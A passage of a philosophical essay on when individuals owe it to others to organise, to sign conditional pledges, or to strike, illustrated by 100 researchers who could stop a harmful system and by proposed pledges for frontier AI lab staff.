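He grants that Collins might be right about basic duties, but he holds that groups without procedures have duties that derive from what morality demands of their members. On his account, a group has an obligation to do something if it is morally important and the members would ensure it, in a normal way, by caring as much as morality can demand of them. Caring in this sense means noticing what threatens the thing one cares about and working to protect it.

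If the 100 researchers all cared that much and a thousand people faced injury, they would probably ask one another what they thought, discover that they agreed, and look for 30 who would refuse, enough to stop the project. But suppose that 75 of them would lose their right to live in the country along with their jobs, and that morality can't demand that people give up that right. Only 25 might then refuse, which is too few, so on this account the team would have no obligation to stop the project by refusing. The joint duty therefore depends on how much can be demanded of each individual, which talk of "the team's duty" can easily hide.

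### Which thirty?

If the team does have a duty to stop the project, a researcher still doesn't know what she herself should do. Schulz points out that "We ought to stop climate change" doesn't answer the question "What ought I to do about climate change?" The team's duty to stop the project doesn't give each researcher a duty to stop it, because what is true of a group may not be true of its members. For example, the set of even numbers has infinitely many members, but the number 4, which belongs to the set, does not.

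Schulz argues that deriving her duty from the team's requires a further moral premise, which he calls a distributive scheme. He imagines a student climate society with three members, Aisha, Betty and Carlos, that has a duty to organise a protest. The protest needs permits, a social media campaign and a banner. Even if each student takes exactly one task, there are six ways to share them out, and the society's duty doesn't determine which they should choose. Similarly, ten guests sharing a birthday cake could take equal slices, give more to the hungriest, make sure that everyone gets some, or hold a lottery.

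The researchers have a similar choice, except that none of them can refuse part of the project and risk only part of her job. They could draw lots to decide which 30 will refuse. They could ask those with savings and secure residence to go first, or those whom the company would find hardest to replace. They could also agree that all 100 will refuse, which treats everyone alike and leaves a wide margin for people who drop out, but exposes 70 more people than the threshold requires. Each scheme would stop the project if people kept to it, so the researchers have to choose based on fairness and the risk that some people will not keep to it.

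Blame can't be shared out the way risk can. Schulz describes a blackmailer who takes on a partner and so does only half the work, but this doesn't halve her blame. Likewise, a researcher who does a small part of building the system can't conclude from the size of the team that her share of the guilt is small.

Existing theories give limited help with this problem. Wringe suggests that members should do their part in a pattern of action that would fulfil the group's duty, if others are doing or are likely to do theirs. Collins objects that this could create contradictory duties. Suppose 29 researchers are preparing to refuse next week and 70 are preparing to stay at work and negotiate, and either plan would succeed if the last researcher joined it. She would have a duty both to refuse and not to refuse. For collectives, Collins proposes that members use their roles to get the group's procedure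 to assign tasks that are sufficient to fulfil the duty. Schulz notes that this endorses any sufficient assignment without specifying which would be fair. Schwenkenbecher treats fairness as secondary, since an unjust division of burdens need not cancel the obligation. A colleague may reasonably give less towards a farewell present if others aren't paying their share, but refusing an unfair share is less acceptable when someone's life depends on it. A researcher who resents her richer colleagues for keeping quiet has a legitimate complaint, but it may not excuse her from doing her part.

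Organised groups have often decided in advance who will do what. When a lifeboat crew sees someone drowning, each member takes her usual place, whereas bystanders who find the same boat must first work out who can steer and who will pull the swimmer in. A union with a strike fund and elected representatives has settled some of these questions before any dispute begins. But whoever drew up its rules had to decide who would carry which burdens, and members can still contest that decision.

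### What the dispute changes for the team

Collins would say that nobody yet has a duty to stop the project, because none of the 100 researchers can stop it alone and no group exists that could have the duty. Each researcher must instead respond to the others and, where it would help, work towards forming a group that can act. Björnsson and Schwenkenbecher could say that the researchers may already have the duty as a plurality, and that organising is one way to fulfil it. The practical advice for each researcher is much the same on both views. She should find out what her colleagues think, be ready to do her part if enough of them will do theirs, and not excuse herself because she can't succeed alone. Both sides also agree that once the team has an association with a working procedure, the association itself can have duties.

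Collins and her opponents disagree about what has gone wrong if nobody acts. Collins would find up to 100 separate failures of duty, excluding anyone who had tried to bring the others together. Her opponents can also say that the team failed, and the team includes the person who tried. That person might reasonably say "we should have stopped it" while denying that she personally did anything wrong.

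The two views differ most clearly when success was never possible. Björnsson imagines three people who could rescue a drowning swimmer only by acting together. Two of them would refuse whatever the third did, but the third, who is willing, has no evidence of this. He thinks that the three have a duty to rescue the swimmer, but that the willing one has no duty to signal her willingness, because it would achieve nothing. Collins denies that the three have a duty. She accepts that the willing one should signal if she would sacrifice nothing at all by doing so, since the others would then know that the failure was theirs alone. In the running example, suppose that 75 researchers would never refuse, whatever anyone said to them, and nobody knows it. On Björnsson's view, the team could still have a duty to stop the project, but a willing researcher would have no duty to offer to join a refusal.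 On Collins's view, the researcher would have a duty to make the offer if it required no sacrifice, but at most companies it would require some.

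## When must an individual help to form a group?

Collins and her critics would both advise a researcher on the team of 100 to find out what her colleagues think. But it doesn't follow, from the fact that she could call a meeting this week, that she does wrong if she doesn't. Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* offers the most direct argument that she sometimes would:

1. Only moral agents can have duties to act.
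2. Among groups, only collectives, which have a decision-making procedure, are moral agents.
3. An agent can have a duty to do something only if it is able to do it.
4. Only a collective can do some morally desirable things.
5. So no individual has a duty to do those things, and where no collective exists, nobody does.
6. But individuals can take steps towards forming a collective.
7. So individuals can have duties to take those steps, and the collective, once formed, acquires the duty to act.

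If the argument stopped at the fifth step, a company could prevent its staff from organising and so ensure that none of them ever had a duty to stop its projects. Schwenkenbecher and other philosophers who think that groups can have duties without being agents reject the first premise, but they can still accept that individuals sometimes have a duty to organise.

The conclusion is only that individuals can have such duties, since being able to take a step doesn't oblige anyone to take it. The fourth premise also fits the running example badly. If 30 researchers happened to refuse on the same morning without talking to one another, they would stop the project without forming a collective.

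Collins's later theory covers this case. In *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, she treats collectivisation duties as one kind of "coordination duty". The other kind, a "responsiveness duty", requires people to respond to one another, aiming directly at the outcome, without forming a collective. Thirty researchers who agree to refuse may not need to form one. But if the company offers to delay the launch by six months for safety tests, they can accept or reject the offer as a group only if they have some way of making decisions together.

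### The conditions

*Group Duties* gives conditions for coordination duties in general. In the simplified form that Björnsson uses, each member of an unorganised group has such a duty when:

- the outcome is morally important;
- the group is able to produce it;
- no other group is better placed to produce it; and
- the group would produce it if all its members did what their coordination duties require.

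If a member's efforts would be pointless unless others joined in, she need only signal that she will do her part if they do theirs. Collins requires even this only "within reasonable cost", which she does not define. The book's opening chapter, *The Tripartite Model* (2019), describes the conditions as sufficient. So if one isn't met, a researcher can conclude only that this argument gives her no duty. She might still have one on other grounds.

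Importance is easy to establish in the running example, because the system would injure 1,000 people. Ability depends on how much time is left and on facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether 30 people would refuse. If the launch is ten days away and setting up an association would take a month, the researchers can't stop the project that way, though 30 of them might still be able to refuse together.

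The condition that no other group is better placed is harder to apply. A group should count as better placed only if there is a real prospect that it will act. Otherwise the condition would excuse almost any workforce, because the company that orders a project can usually cancel it with a single decision, and so seems better placed than its researchers. A regulator that is about to rule on the system might qualify, but managers who have heard the objections and gone ahead would not. A researcher who has never raised the problem with her managers doesn't yet know whether they would act. She also belongs to the company, and Collins thinks that when a collective has a duty, its members have duties to use their roles to help it comply. So the researcher should normally raise the problem with her managers before or while she organises.

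Under the last condition, whether the duty exists can depend on how much individuals would have to sacrifice. Suppose all 100 researchers talk frankly. If 35 turn out to be willing to refuse, the project will stop. But if only 20 are willing, because the rest can't reasonably risk their jobs, the project would go ahead even if everyone did all that is required of them. In that case, the researchers have no duty under Collins's conditions.

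These duties are objective, so a researcher can have one without knowing it. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, prefers to start from what the people involved know. In her example, her friend Jane had a bad fall on a trail ride, and she and the other rider, Alice, immediately stopped to help. Collins replies that before asking what the agents know, we have to establish who they are and whether the group is one of them. The disagreement makes little difference to the researchers at first. Unlike the riders, they can't see at a glance what the others want, so on either view they should begin by asking.

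### The first week

Collins requires steps that are "responsive". On the definition that Björnsson quotes, a person is responsive to someone else when she tries to get him to respond to reasons or duties that she believes he has. A researcher who shows a colleague evidence that the system will injure people is being responsive. If she resigns quietly, she isn't, because she isn't trying to get anyone else to act. She also isn't being responsive if she threatens to spread gossip about him unless he refuses, since she is relying on his fear. The definition depends on her aim, so a conversation that persuades nobody still counts. An engineer who is wrong about the project can also be responsive, because the definition requires only that she believes her colleagues have the duty.

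Collins doesn't say what anyone should do in the first week, but a researcher could apply her account like this:

- Check what the system is for, and raise the problem with someone who could cancel it.
- Ask three or four trusted colleagues privately what they think.
- Tell them on what terms she would refuse. "I will if 29 others will" doesn't commit her to refusing with only eleven others.
- Find out whether anyone has already started organising and, if so, offer to help.
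- If nobody has, propose a way to decide. This could be a meeting on Thursday at which a majority decides whether to draft a conditional pledge, with one person keeping the list of names.

Checking for existing efforts matters because rival pledges can split the signatures. If two pledges each need 30 signatures and get 20, neither takes effect, even though 40 people are willing to refuse. Collins discusses an emergency in which three people are present but only two are needed. If it isn't yet clear who should stand aside, each has a duty to act until enough people are acting, and then anyone left should keep out of the way. A team of 100 doesn't need 100 organisers, so the same is true of organising.

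In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins defends a duty to signal willingness to coordinate when people could do more good together than the sum of what each could do alone. A signed pledge gives colleagues more assurance than a remark over lunch, which is easy to take back, but it also exposes the signer to more risk. A researcher could reasonably start with the remark and wait to sign until she knows who will see her signature.

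### Once the group exists

Suppose 40 researchers come to the meeting and agree to decide by majority vote. If each is committed to the results, except when she has strong enough reasons to depart from them, they have the kind of procedure that Collins requires of a collective. *The Tripartite Model* adds that carrying out the group's decisions must require actions by members that also count as the group's own. Collins's example is a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it because the state has decided that schools will, so we can't explain what she is doing without mentioning the state.

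A group can also want something that none of its members wants. Collins imagines three friends at the beach who agree on pizza because each is trying to please the others, though all would have preferred something else. Researchers who overestimate one another's caution could similarly settle on a petition when they would all rather refuse, though a secret ballot would make this less likely.

On Collins's view, nobody had a duty before the meeting to stop the project. The association can now have that duty, if it is able to stop the project, and each member then has a "membership duty" to use her role to help the association do its duty. What a member should do depends on how the association makes decisions. If it votes, she should attend, argue and vote. If it works by consensus, she should keep talking to try to reach agreement. If the association assigns her to the group that will refuse,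 her refusal becomes part of what the association does.

A group that already exists when a problem arises can have a duty to act before anyone starts a discussion. Collins says that if the trail riders had been choosing their routes and speeds together, they were already a collective, and that collective had a duty to help Jane as soon as she came off her horse. By the same reasoning, an association that researchers founded over pay could have a duty to oppose a dangerous project as soon as management proposed it.

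Bill Wringe worries that a member could escape a membership duty by leaving the group. Collins agrees that this is a fair concern but replies that someone who leaves may still have ordinary duties to rejoin, to put pressure on the group from outside or to pursue the outcome independently. So a researcher who leaves the association the night before it votes to refuse can't assume she is free of all responsibility for what happens next.

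### Other routes to the duty

While Collins bases the duty to organise on what people could achieve together, Larry May starts from what they fail to do. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1992), he uses "collective inaction" for cases where people could have acted as a group but did not, without ever deciding as a group to do nothing. He thinks they can share responsibility for the resulting harm. If the researchers never discuss the matter and do nothing, that will be collective inaction in May's sense.

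In *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts* (2011), Tracy Isaacs discusses "putative" groups, whose members are not yet organised but could be. When it is clear what these people would have to do together, each can work out her own obligations from what the group would be obliged to do if it existed. This works for "thirty of us must refuse", but not for "make the industry safe", which could mean many different things. Collins's account may be more useful when the goal is clear but the method isn't, because the group can form first and choose a method afterwards.

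In her thesis, *Individuals, society and the world*, Elizabeth Cripps builds on May to argue that people whose separate acts predictably add up to harm share a weak but morally significant form of responsibility for it. They then have a collective duty to end the harm or put it right, and each has a corresponding individual duty. Cripps also thinks that people can form a group simply by depending on one another through a common goal, purpose or interest, even if they don't realise it. The 100 researchers might therefore already be a group in her sense, whereas Collins wouldn't count them even as a coalition until they knew that they shared a goal.

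In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Cripps distinguishes promoting collective action from "mimicking" it, or doing what a fair collective scheme would require of you if one existed. She thinks promoting collective action should usually come first. A researcher who refuses alone because everyone ought to refuse is mimicking a joint refusal, and could promote one by calling a meeting.

People's future contributions to a wrong can also give them a reason to organise. Kahn (2019), in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, applies Collins's idea to structural injustice, which many people help to sustain through ordinary behaviour. She argues that anyone likely to contribute in future has a precautionary duty now to act responsively with a view to forming a collective that can end the injustice. This explains why a researcher about to join the dangerous project might have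 more reason to organise than someone in the payroll department. But a researcher can stop contributing to a project by resigning, whereas it is hard to stop contributing to an unjust economy. A researcher who resigned would seem to lose Kahn's reason for organising, though she might still have Collins's if her former colleagues would listen to her.

In later work, Kahn combines the duty to collectivise with a duty of restraint. For harms that arise only when many people's acts combine, people should work towards institutions that will reliably prevent them. In the meantime, they should avoid contributing where restraint could help to prevent serious harm. A researcher who followed both duties would help to build an association and would sometimes refuse work before the association was ready.

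In *Coalitions of the willing and responsibilities to protect* (2014), Toni Erskine proposes that when a population needs rescue and no suitable institution will act, states can sometimes have a duty to form a temporary association that will. Similarly, if an existing staff association refuses to discuss the project, its members might have a duty to set up a committee for this one dispute.

Erskine places moral responsibility on an informal coalition's members. Collins (2014), in *Are ‘Coalitions of the Willing’ Moral Agents?*, argues that the coalition itself can be a moral agent. Otherwise, she says, we would have to punish individual states for decisions they had limited control over, because the coalition had to reach a unified position. Collins also accepts that a collective may exist for only a few minutes. So even when a researcher has a duty to help form a group, the group need not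 be a union or anything else permanent.

### Is the duty too vague?

A duty to "take steps" seems to let a researcher do very little. It leaves open whether one conversation is enough and who should speak first. Schulz showed that a group's duty doesn't determine how its members should divide the work. The problem is worse before the group exists, because any of the 100 could call the meeting and each can wait for someone else.

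Many ordinary duties are just as open-ended. A duty to help those in need lets people choose whom to help and how, but they must help someone. Similarly, if after a month a researcher has told none of her colleagues what she thinks, she has done nothing that counts as organising. A rough answer to the problem of who goes first is that she should start if she doesn't know of anyone who has. If someone else turns out to have started too, they can join forces.

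Collins thinks that when people have no shared procedure, each must attempt what looks like her part of the best plan. A procedure replaces some of this guesswork with definite tasks, so the vagueness of the duty gives the researchers a reason to agree on one early. But a procedure doesn't settle how much effort is enough, and Collins can't say how much is without interpreting "reasonable cost".

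### Can anyone form a group alone?

A researcher cannot stop the project or found an association alone. If "ought implies can" means she has no duty to stop the project alone, it seems to mean she has no duty to form a group either. Collins avoids this problem by requiring her only to take steps towards forming one. For example, she has both the ability and the opportunity to ask a colleague what he thinks, whatever he answers.

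An opponent can ask what makes such a conversation a step "towards" a group. If it must actually lead to one, the difficulty returns, because success depends on other people. If it only has to aim at one, a researcher could satisfy the duty by talking to people who will never listen. On Collins's definition of responsiveness, the aim is enough, but she also requires that the group be able to produce the outcome and that it would do so if everyone did what was required. Even so, a willing person whose colleagues will never join her can have a duty to make a pointless offer, if she loses nothing by making it.

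A different regress arises if people can adopt a procedure only by using another procedure to choose it. In small groups, conversation stops the regress. In Collins's beach example, the friends start talking about lunch without first voting on how to choose it, and by taking part each tacitly commits to whatever they agree on. Even someone who stays silent because she doesn't mind where they eat is taking part. Treating silence as commitment is less convincing in a large team, where people may be silent because they are afraid, so whoever runs the meeting should ask for explicit agreement.

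One person can nevertheless get a large team talking. Suppose a researcher speaks to two colleagues in the first week, and in each later week everyone who has heard speaks to two people who haven't. By the end of the fourth week, 81 of the 100 will know. She depends on others to pass the word on, and some will keep quiet, so it will probably take longer.

### Too many possible groups

A researcher needs to help form only one group, because the duty depends on an outcome and any group that can stop the project will do. The 100 researchers could form more than 10³⁰ different groups, counting every possible combination of members, and it would be absurd for a researcher to owe something to each.

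The number of important outcomes is a harder problem. Climate change, global poverty and a polluted local river might all call for more organisation than exists now, and so might several of her employer's other projects. If she owed an hour a week to each of 200 causes, she would need 32 more hours than there are in a week. Collins acknowledges, in a passage Gendreau quotes, that her theory will produce "an abundance of coordination duties".

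Some of these duties take no effort. Björnsson describes a small ferry that would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways at once. Collins says the passengers have coordination duties not to capsize it, which they perform by sitting quietly. Some causes already have a group better placed to act, so nobody needs to found a new one, although people may still have reason to support the existing group. Collins also suggests in *Beyond Individualism* that group-based duties may leave little room for more individualistic duties in matters such as global poverty. If so, some group-based duties replace individualistic ones instead of adding to them.

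These replies reduce the burden, but a researcher still has to choose between the remaining causes. She has good reason to favour those where few people could make the difference, she is one of them, and nobody else has started. The running example fits because only 100 people could refuse and she already knows many of them, whereas she is one of billions who could help to cut carbon emissions. Someone who works for a company with many dangerous projects may still owe much more than other people. These duties are pro tanto, so more urgent ones can outweigh them. But a researcher who says she was too busy with better causes has a good excuse only if she was working on them.

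### If the group never forms

Suppose she speaks to 40 colleagues over six weeks, and 11 say they would join her in refusing. She proposes a conditional pledge and calls two meetings, but nobody comes to the second, and the company launches the system. She has still fulfilled her duty, because it required her only to take steps towards forming a group, not to succeed in founding an association or stopping the project.

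Collins gives no precise test of when someone has done enough. On a reasonable reading of her conditions, a researcher should make sure that the colleagues who could make a difference know about the danger and the terms on which she would join them. She should also propose or back at least one workable way to decide, and respond seriously to other people's proposals. After that, she can stop when a further step would demand more of her than its chance of success justifies. A single email that nobody opens wouldn't meet this standard, but she wouldn't have to approach all 100 people either.

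A researcher's motives don't affect whether she has fulfilled the duty. If she calls the meetings mainly to embarrass a manager she dislikes, she has still done what the duty requires, though on Collins's view she doesn't deserve moral praise.

If the company plans a second version of the system, she may have to start again. A new report might show that the first version has injured people, or she might hear that 20 people who previously kept quiet have begun to object. Together with the 12 who were already willing, they could stop the project if all 32 refused.

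## What does each worker owe while others remain undecided?

A researcher on the team of 100 may say that she would refuse to build the system if enough of her colleagues would, but that they won't. If that excuses her, it excuses all of them, since each can say the same about the rest. The team would then build something that every member thinks is seriously wrong, and nobody would be at fault.

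Robert Goodin argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) that people who are all unwilling to do their part in a joint effort can't excuse one another. Nobody escapes a duty just by being unwilling to do it. Other people's unwillingness can excuse someone from her part only if she would do it if they did theirs.

Suppose 29 colleagues told our researcher tomorrow that they were refusing. She has an excuse for working today if she would join them, but if she would look for another reason to stay, she is using their reluctance as a pretext. She may not know which she would do until it happens, because it is easy to assume one would act well in a situation one never expects to face.

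### What she would do if others acted

Pinkert (2015) arrives at a similar requirement in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*. He imagines Ann and Ben, who each own a factory on the same river and employ 100 people. Either factory's waste is enough to kill the fish that support another 100 people downstream. If only one owner switched to clean production, that factory would go out of business and the fish would die anyway. So 300 people keep their livelihoods if both produce cleanly, 200 if both pollute, and 100 if only one pollutes.

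Each owner would pollute whatever the other did, and both know this. Since Ben will pollute anyway, Ann saves 100 jobs by polluting, and the same is true of Ben. Kagan would say that neither does anything wrong. Pinkert agrees about their actions but finds fault with their characters. He thinks people should do what is best as things stand, and should also be people who would do what was best if others acted differently. Ann fails the second requirement because she would pollute even if Ben stopped. If she were willing to stop when he did, only Ben would be at fault, although she would still be polluting because he hadn't stopped.

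On this view, a researcher who keeps working when her colleagues are unwilling to stop may be acting rightly, even if she would have kept working had they been willing. Her fault in that case is that she doesn't care enough about the people the system will injure. Goodin is stricter and doesn't accept her colleagues' unwillingness as an excuse for her at all.

Pinkert's requirement may not prevent a bad outcome when people must choose at the same moment. Ann must then act on what she expects Ben to do. Clean production is the better bet if she thinks Ben is more than one-third likely to choose it too. Two well-meaning owners who each put the chance at 30% will both pollute without violating the requirement. If they could have talked beforehand, however, it gives grounds to fault them for not agreeing to produce cleanly.

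Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, thinks someone sometimes has a reason to play her part even if too few others are willing to play theirs. A researcher could accept this and still keep working, because the prospect of losing her job for nothing might outweigh that reason.

### Showing that she is willing

All 100 researchers could be willing in the way Goodin and Pinkert require and still build the system, because none of them can see that the others are willing. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, describes three friends who find a broken-down car that they can move only if all three push. Two dislike the driver and sit down by the road. The third has no duty to push alone, but she should push if the others do, or if they show they are ready to.

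In *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal*, Lawford-Smith, like Collins, argues that people in such situations should make their willingness to act known. At the least, they should not give others reason to believe that nobody will act. If 100 researchers all stay silent, each one's silence helps convince the other 99 that nobody will.

Björnsson pointed out that a signal can also be pointless if nobody else is willing. Lawford-Smith replies that signalling is usually at least much less burdensome than acting, and may take no more than a nod in answer to a raised eyebrow. She makes an exception where signalling is far too much to ask, as in a labour camp where informers could get the signaller shot.

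Signals that require little sacrifice are also less convincing. Lawford-Smith imagines meeting someone whose T-shirt says she will offset all her greenhouse gas emissions if you will too. The shirt is impressive until you find activists around the corner handing them out for free. Lawford-Smith therefore prefers signals that require at least a moderate sacrifice, such as publicly boycotting unethical goods. She thinks that sacrifice can be too great for what one person's boycott achieves directly, yet reasonable if it helps form a capable group.

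Refusing alone would be a researcher's equivalent of a boycott. If she signs a conditional pledge instead, she gives up little at the time but commits herself to a large sacrifice later, so colleagues who expect her to keep her word have reason to believe her.

Lawford-Smith says that a group can solve this kind of problem if all its members are conditionally committed, they all know this, and somebody triggers the commitments once there are enough. A conditional pledge can meet all three conditions.

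### What signing costs

Let *c* be the personal cost of refusing and *q* the chance that the pledge reaches 30 names if our researcher signs. Refusing unconditionally costs her *c* for certain, while signing the pledge has an expected cost of *q* times *c*. If *c* is $200,000 in lost pay and *q* is 10%, the expected cost of signing is $20,000.

This eases the assurance problem, because she risks punishment only if at least 29 others have promised to refuse with her. That risk may also be smaller, since a company may find it harder to punish 30 people than one.

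The table assumes that each of the other 99 researchers signs independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each colleague signs | Chance that the pledge takes effect if she signs (*q*) | Her expected cost | If it takes effect, chance that it needed her signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 0.017*c* | 45% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.6*c* | 15% |
| 40% | 99% | 0.99*c* | 0.8% |

When each colleague is 20% likely to join in, refusing outright would cost a worker *c* for a 0.8% chance of being decisive. Signing the pledge gives her the same chance at less than a fiftieth of the expected cost. At 40%, if she signs, she is almost certain to bear the full cost, and her signature almost never makes the difference. If she wants the project stopped but would rather other people lost their jobs over it, she does best not to sign.

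A researcher who holds back because she expects others to sign is free-riding. Unions face the same problem, and a conditional pledge does nothing to prevent it. If too many researchers hold back, the pledge fails. Once the required 30 people have signed, she can truthfully say that nobody needs her to sign. Before then, she is leaving the sacrifice to colleagues who know no more than she does about whether it will succeed.

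A pledge can also fail because everyone expects it to. If our researcher expects nobody else to sign, she may not bother, since signing would neither harm nor benefit her.

### Paying people when the pledge fails

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok designed a remedy for this called the dominant assurance contract. Under an ordinary assurance contract, people promise money towards something that would benefit them all and get it back if too few contribute. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) notes that Tabarrok's version adds a bonus to the refund.

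Suppose a wealthy backer promises $5,000 to every signer if fewer than 30 people have signed by the end of the month. A researcher who is sure the pledge will fail now has a reason to sign, because she expects to be paid. But if enough people sign for that reason, the pledge succeeds. The backer would pay at most $145,000, to 29 signers, and nothing if the pledge took effect.

The bonus works less well when success is likely. It would have to equal *qc*/(1 − *q*) to cover a signer's whole expected cost, leaving aside any value she puts on stopping the project. With *c* at $200,000, that is about $3,600 when colleagues are 20% likely to sign, about $300,000 at 30%, and over $19 million at 40%. A modest bonus could therefore get a pledge started when it seems unlikely to succeed, but it would do little to stop people from leaving others to sign a promising one.

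Paying signers also makes their signatures less convincing, much as giving away the T-shirts did, because some might sign for the $5,000 with no intention of refusing. Tabarrok's scheme can guard against this by collecting contributions in advance, but the organiser of a refusal has to rely on each signer's word.

### Who keeps the names

A researcher may be willing to refuse work alongside 29 others but not want her manager to know this if only eleven others sign. Cashman analyses a scheme he calls a Social Assurance Contract, in which people give a trusted organiser permission to publish their names under a statement, such as a letter from university staff. If at least 200 sign, the organiser publishes all the names together. Otherwise, the organiser destroys the list. Cashman's model covers public statements, and he suggests using the scheme for group whistleblowing and for the committees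 that workers set up before they seek a union election. A conditional pledge to refuse work could use the same rule.

In Cashman's mathematical model, people gain from the scheme only because the names stay secret if it fails. If a failed list leaks, signers are as exposed as if they had signed an open letter, and they have also gone to the trouble of joining the scheme. The gain can also be small. In one worked example, where 0 to 1 measures how favourable conditions are, people sign the contract once conditions reach 0.618 and speak openly once they reach 0.643. Cashman leaves it to future experiments to test how people behave.

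The scheme also assumes that workers are safer when more of them sign. If an employer can punish the fiftieth signer as easily as the fifth, the scheme only adds inconvenience. And it needs some people who would take part regardless of what others did, because in Cashman's model a very large group without them would never start signing.

Signers must also trust whoever holds the list, since a manager could set up a fake pledge to identify objectors. Cashman gives a formula for how much trust the scheme needs. With the numbers he uses to illustrate his main result, people must be about 96% sure that the organiser is honest, or the contract has no advantage over speaking openly.

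Somebody also has to check that each signature belongs to a real member of the team, which usually means knowing who signed. The researchers could ask an outside lawyer or a union to do this. They could also encrypt the list so that several trustees must act together to open it, although Cashman says his own similar design still needs someone to build and audit it.

Management can discover a campaign even when the signatories' names are hidden. A public counter that reads "12 of 30" might encourage hesitant colleagues, but it would also prompt management to look for the people who had signed. On a team of 100, a manager could probably guess several of the twelve. The organiser could keep the count secret too, but then willing researchers would learn little about one another until the thirtieth signature.

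### When the pledge takes effect

A pledge that reads "We will refuse if enough of us think the system is dangerous" binds nobody, because signers could always dispute what counts as enough. A usable pledge would specify the project, the tasks signers will decline, how long the refusal will last, a closing date, and whose signatures count. If 10 of the 30 signers are contractors whom the company could replace in a day, the project may continue even though the pledge has reached the required number of signatures.

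Some signers will change their minds. Cashman calculates how many extra names a public statement needs to allow for this, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals. If 30 refusals are needed and up to five signers might back out, the threshold should be 35. If up to a quarter might back out, it should be 40. If six signers are certain to refuse and up to a quarter of the others might back out, 38 is enough.

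This safety margin can make the pledge much less likely to take effect. If each colleague is 30% likely to sign, raising the threshold from 30 signers to 40 cuts the chance from 60% to about 3%. Colleagues might sign more readily if they knew they would be among at least 40, but their willingness would have to rise a lot to make up the difference.

One compromise is to keep the threshold at 30 but add a confirmation step. When the thirtieth person signs, the organiser shows the signers one another's names, and each has two days to confirm before anyone refuses. This would reveal most changes of mind, but any of the 30 could leak the list. Signers should be free to withdraw before the final count, because withdrawing then does little harm. Someone who backs out afterwards breaks a promise that at least 29 people are relying on, so she needs a much better reason.

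### An unconditional pledge

A group of American technology workers published the Never Again pledge in December 2016, after Donald Trump won the presidency and while talk of a registry of Muslims was in the news. Signers promised not to help build databases that the United States government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin. They also promised to press their employers to collect and keep less of this kind of data, to speak out about misuse, and to resign if their employers forced them to take part. More than 2,800 people signed under their own names.

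Like the 1985–86 pledge against missile-defence research, it was unconditional. But signers gave up nothing unless an employer asked for the work, so each signer's expected loss was *c* times the chance of being asked. A signer who was asked might have had only two or three colleagues who had also signed. A conditional pledge inside her company would have protected her better, but 2,800 public names probably did more to show technology workers across the country that others shared their view.

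It is hard to tell what the pledge achieved. Several large technology companies said that month that they would not help build a Muslim registry, but journalists and campaigners were also pressing them. The new administration never publicly asked the industry for one, so the signers' promise to resign over such a request was never tested.

### Proposals for AI laboratory staff

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, proposed a conditional pledge for researchers at frontier AI laboratories. Under the pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, signers would agree to walk away from their "work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees signed at each of seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. N and K would be set after a survey of what staff would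 accept.

Requiring N signatures at every laboratory addresses the worry that a pledge at one company would help its rivals. One commenter on the post estimated that the laboratories he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI as well. But the requirement makes success much less likely. If each of the seven laboratories independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be about 21%. The proposal's author also expects Chinese researchers to face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs.

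"Walking away" could mean taking a holiday, going on unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but doing only safety research. A holiday would do little harm to a researcher's career, while a walkout could end it, so she can't estimate *c* until she knows which of these will count. Some workers would have a lot to lose. An employee on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for skilled foreigners in the United States, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if the company dismissed her.

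The proposal would publish a running count for each laboratory without naming the laboratories. Its author admits to not knowing a risk-free way to check that signers own the work email addresses they give. The author also hopes a pledge that never took effect would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act on their own. But companies could just as easily take a low count as evidence that their staff aren't worried.

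The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. Lab employees have signed open letters such as Pacing the Frontier, but this pledge would require much more of them.

In November, Abu Baker (2026) suggested on the same forum, in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, that AI researchers strike for between two weeks and a month to demand progress towards an international pause. Researchers outside the companies would join, and strikers would spend the time on policy work and lobbying. Safety researchers would stop technical work too, whereas the May proposal lets people who walk away carry on with safety research.

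Abu Baker argues that acting together across companies would greatly reduce the risk to each striker. That is plausible if a few thousand people take part, as he hopes, but his post sets no threshold and includes no conditional pledge. Someone who stopped work because of it would bear *c* for certain, without knowing whether anyone else would strike. He presents it as an idea rather than a confident proposal and asks readers to point out its flaws. One flaw is that it gives people no way to say "I will if enough others will" before anyone has to stop work.

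## Is there a duty to join a union or to strike?

A conditional pledge commits a researcher to one refusal, on terms she has read. When she joins a union, she agrees to follow future decisions, some of which she will probably oppose. She would need a good reason to think she owes anyone this commitment.

### What a union adds to a pledge

Suppose the pledge works: thirty researchers refuse and the company cancels the project, but six months later it restarts the work under another name. The pledge covered one project and has expired, so somebody would have to collect signatures again. A union would still have its members, officers and money. If it had got the cancellation written into a collective agreement, it could also hold the company to it, where the law allows agreements on such matters.

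In *The Union as a Basic Institution of Society* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Mark Reiff says a union's core functions are to bargain with the employer, check that the employer keeps to the rules and the agreement, represent members in disciplinary cases and lobby the government. Representation may matter most to people who refuse work, because a company can otherwise deal with them one at a time. Abdalla notes that technology workers' protests used to lose momentum after a walkout. Workers have since set up lasting organisations, so firing a few activists is less likely to end a campaign.

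A union can also save money before it needs it. If each of the 100 researchers paid 1% of a $200,000 salary in dues, a year's dues would replace the pay of 30 refusers for about 12 days. With 1,000 members across the company, a year's dues would last four months.

When a union strikes, each member stops work, but only the union can call the strike, as the draft paper *High Liberalism, Strikes, and Direct Action* points out. A union is therefore a collective in Collins's sense, so it can have duties of its own, and its members should help it fulfil them. But this doesn't show that a researcher who isn't a member must join.

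### Paying for what others win

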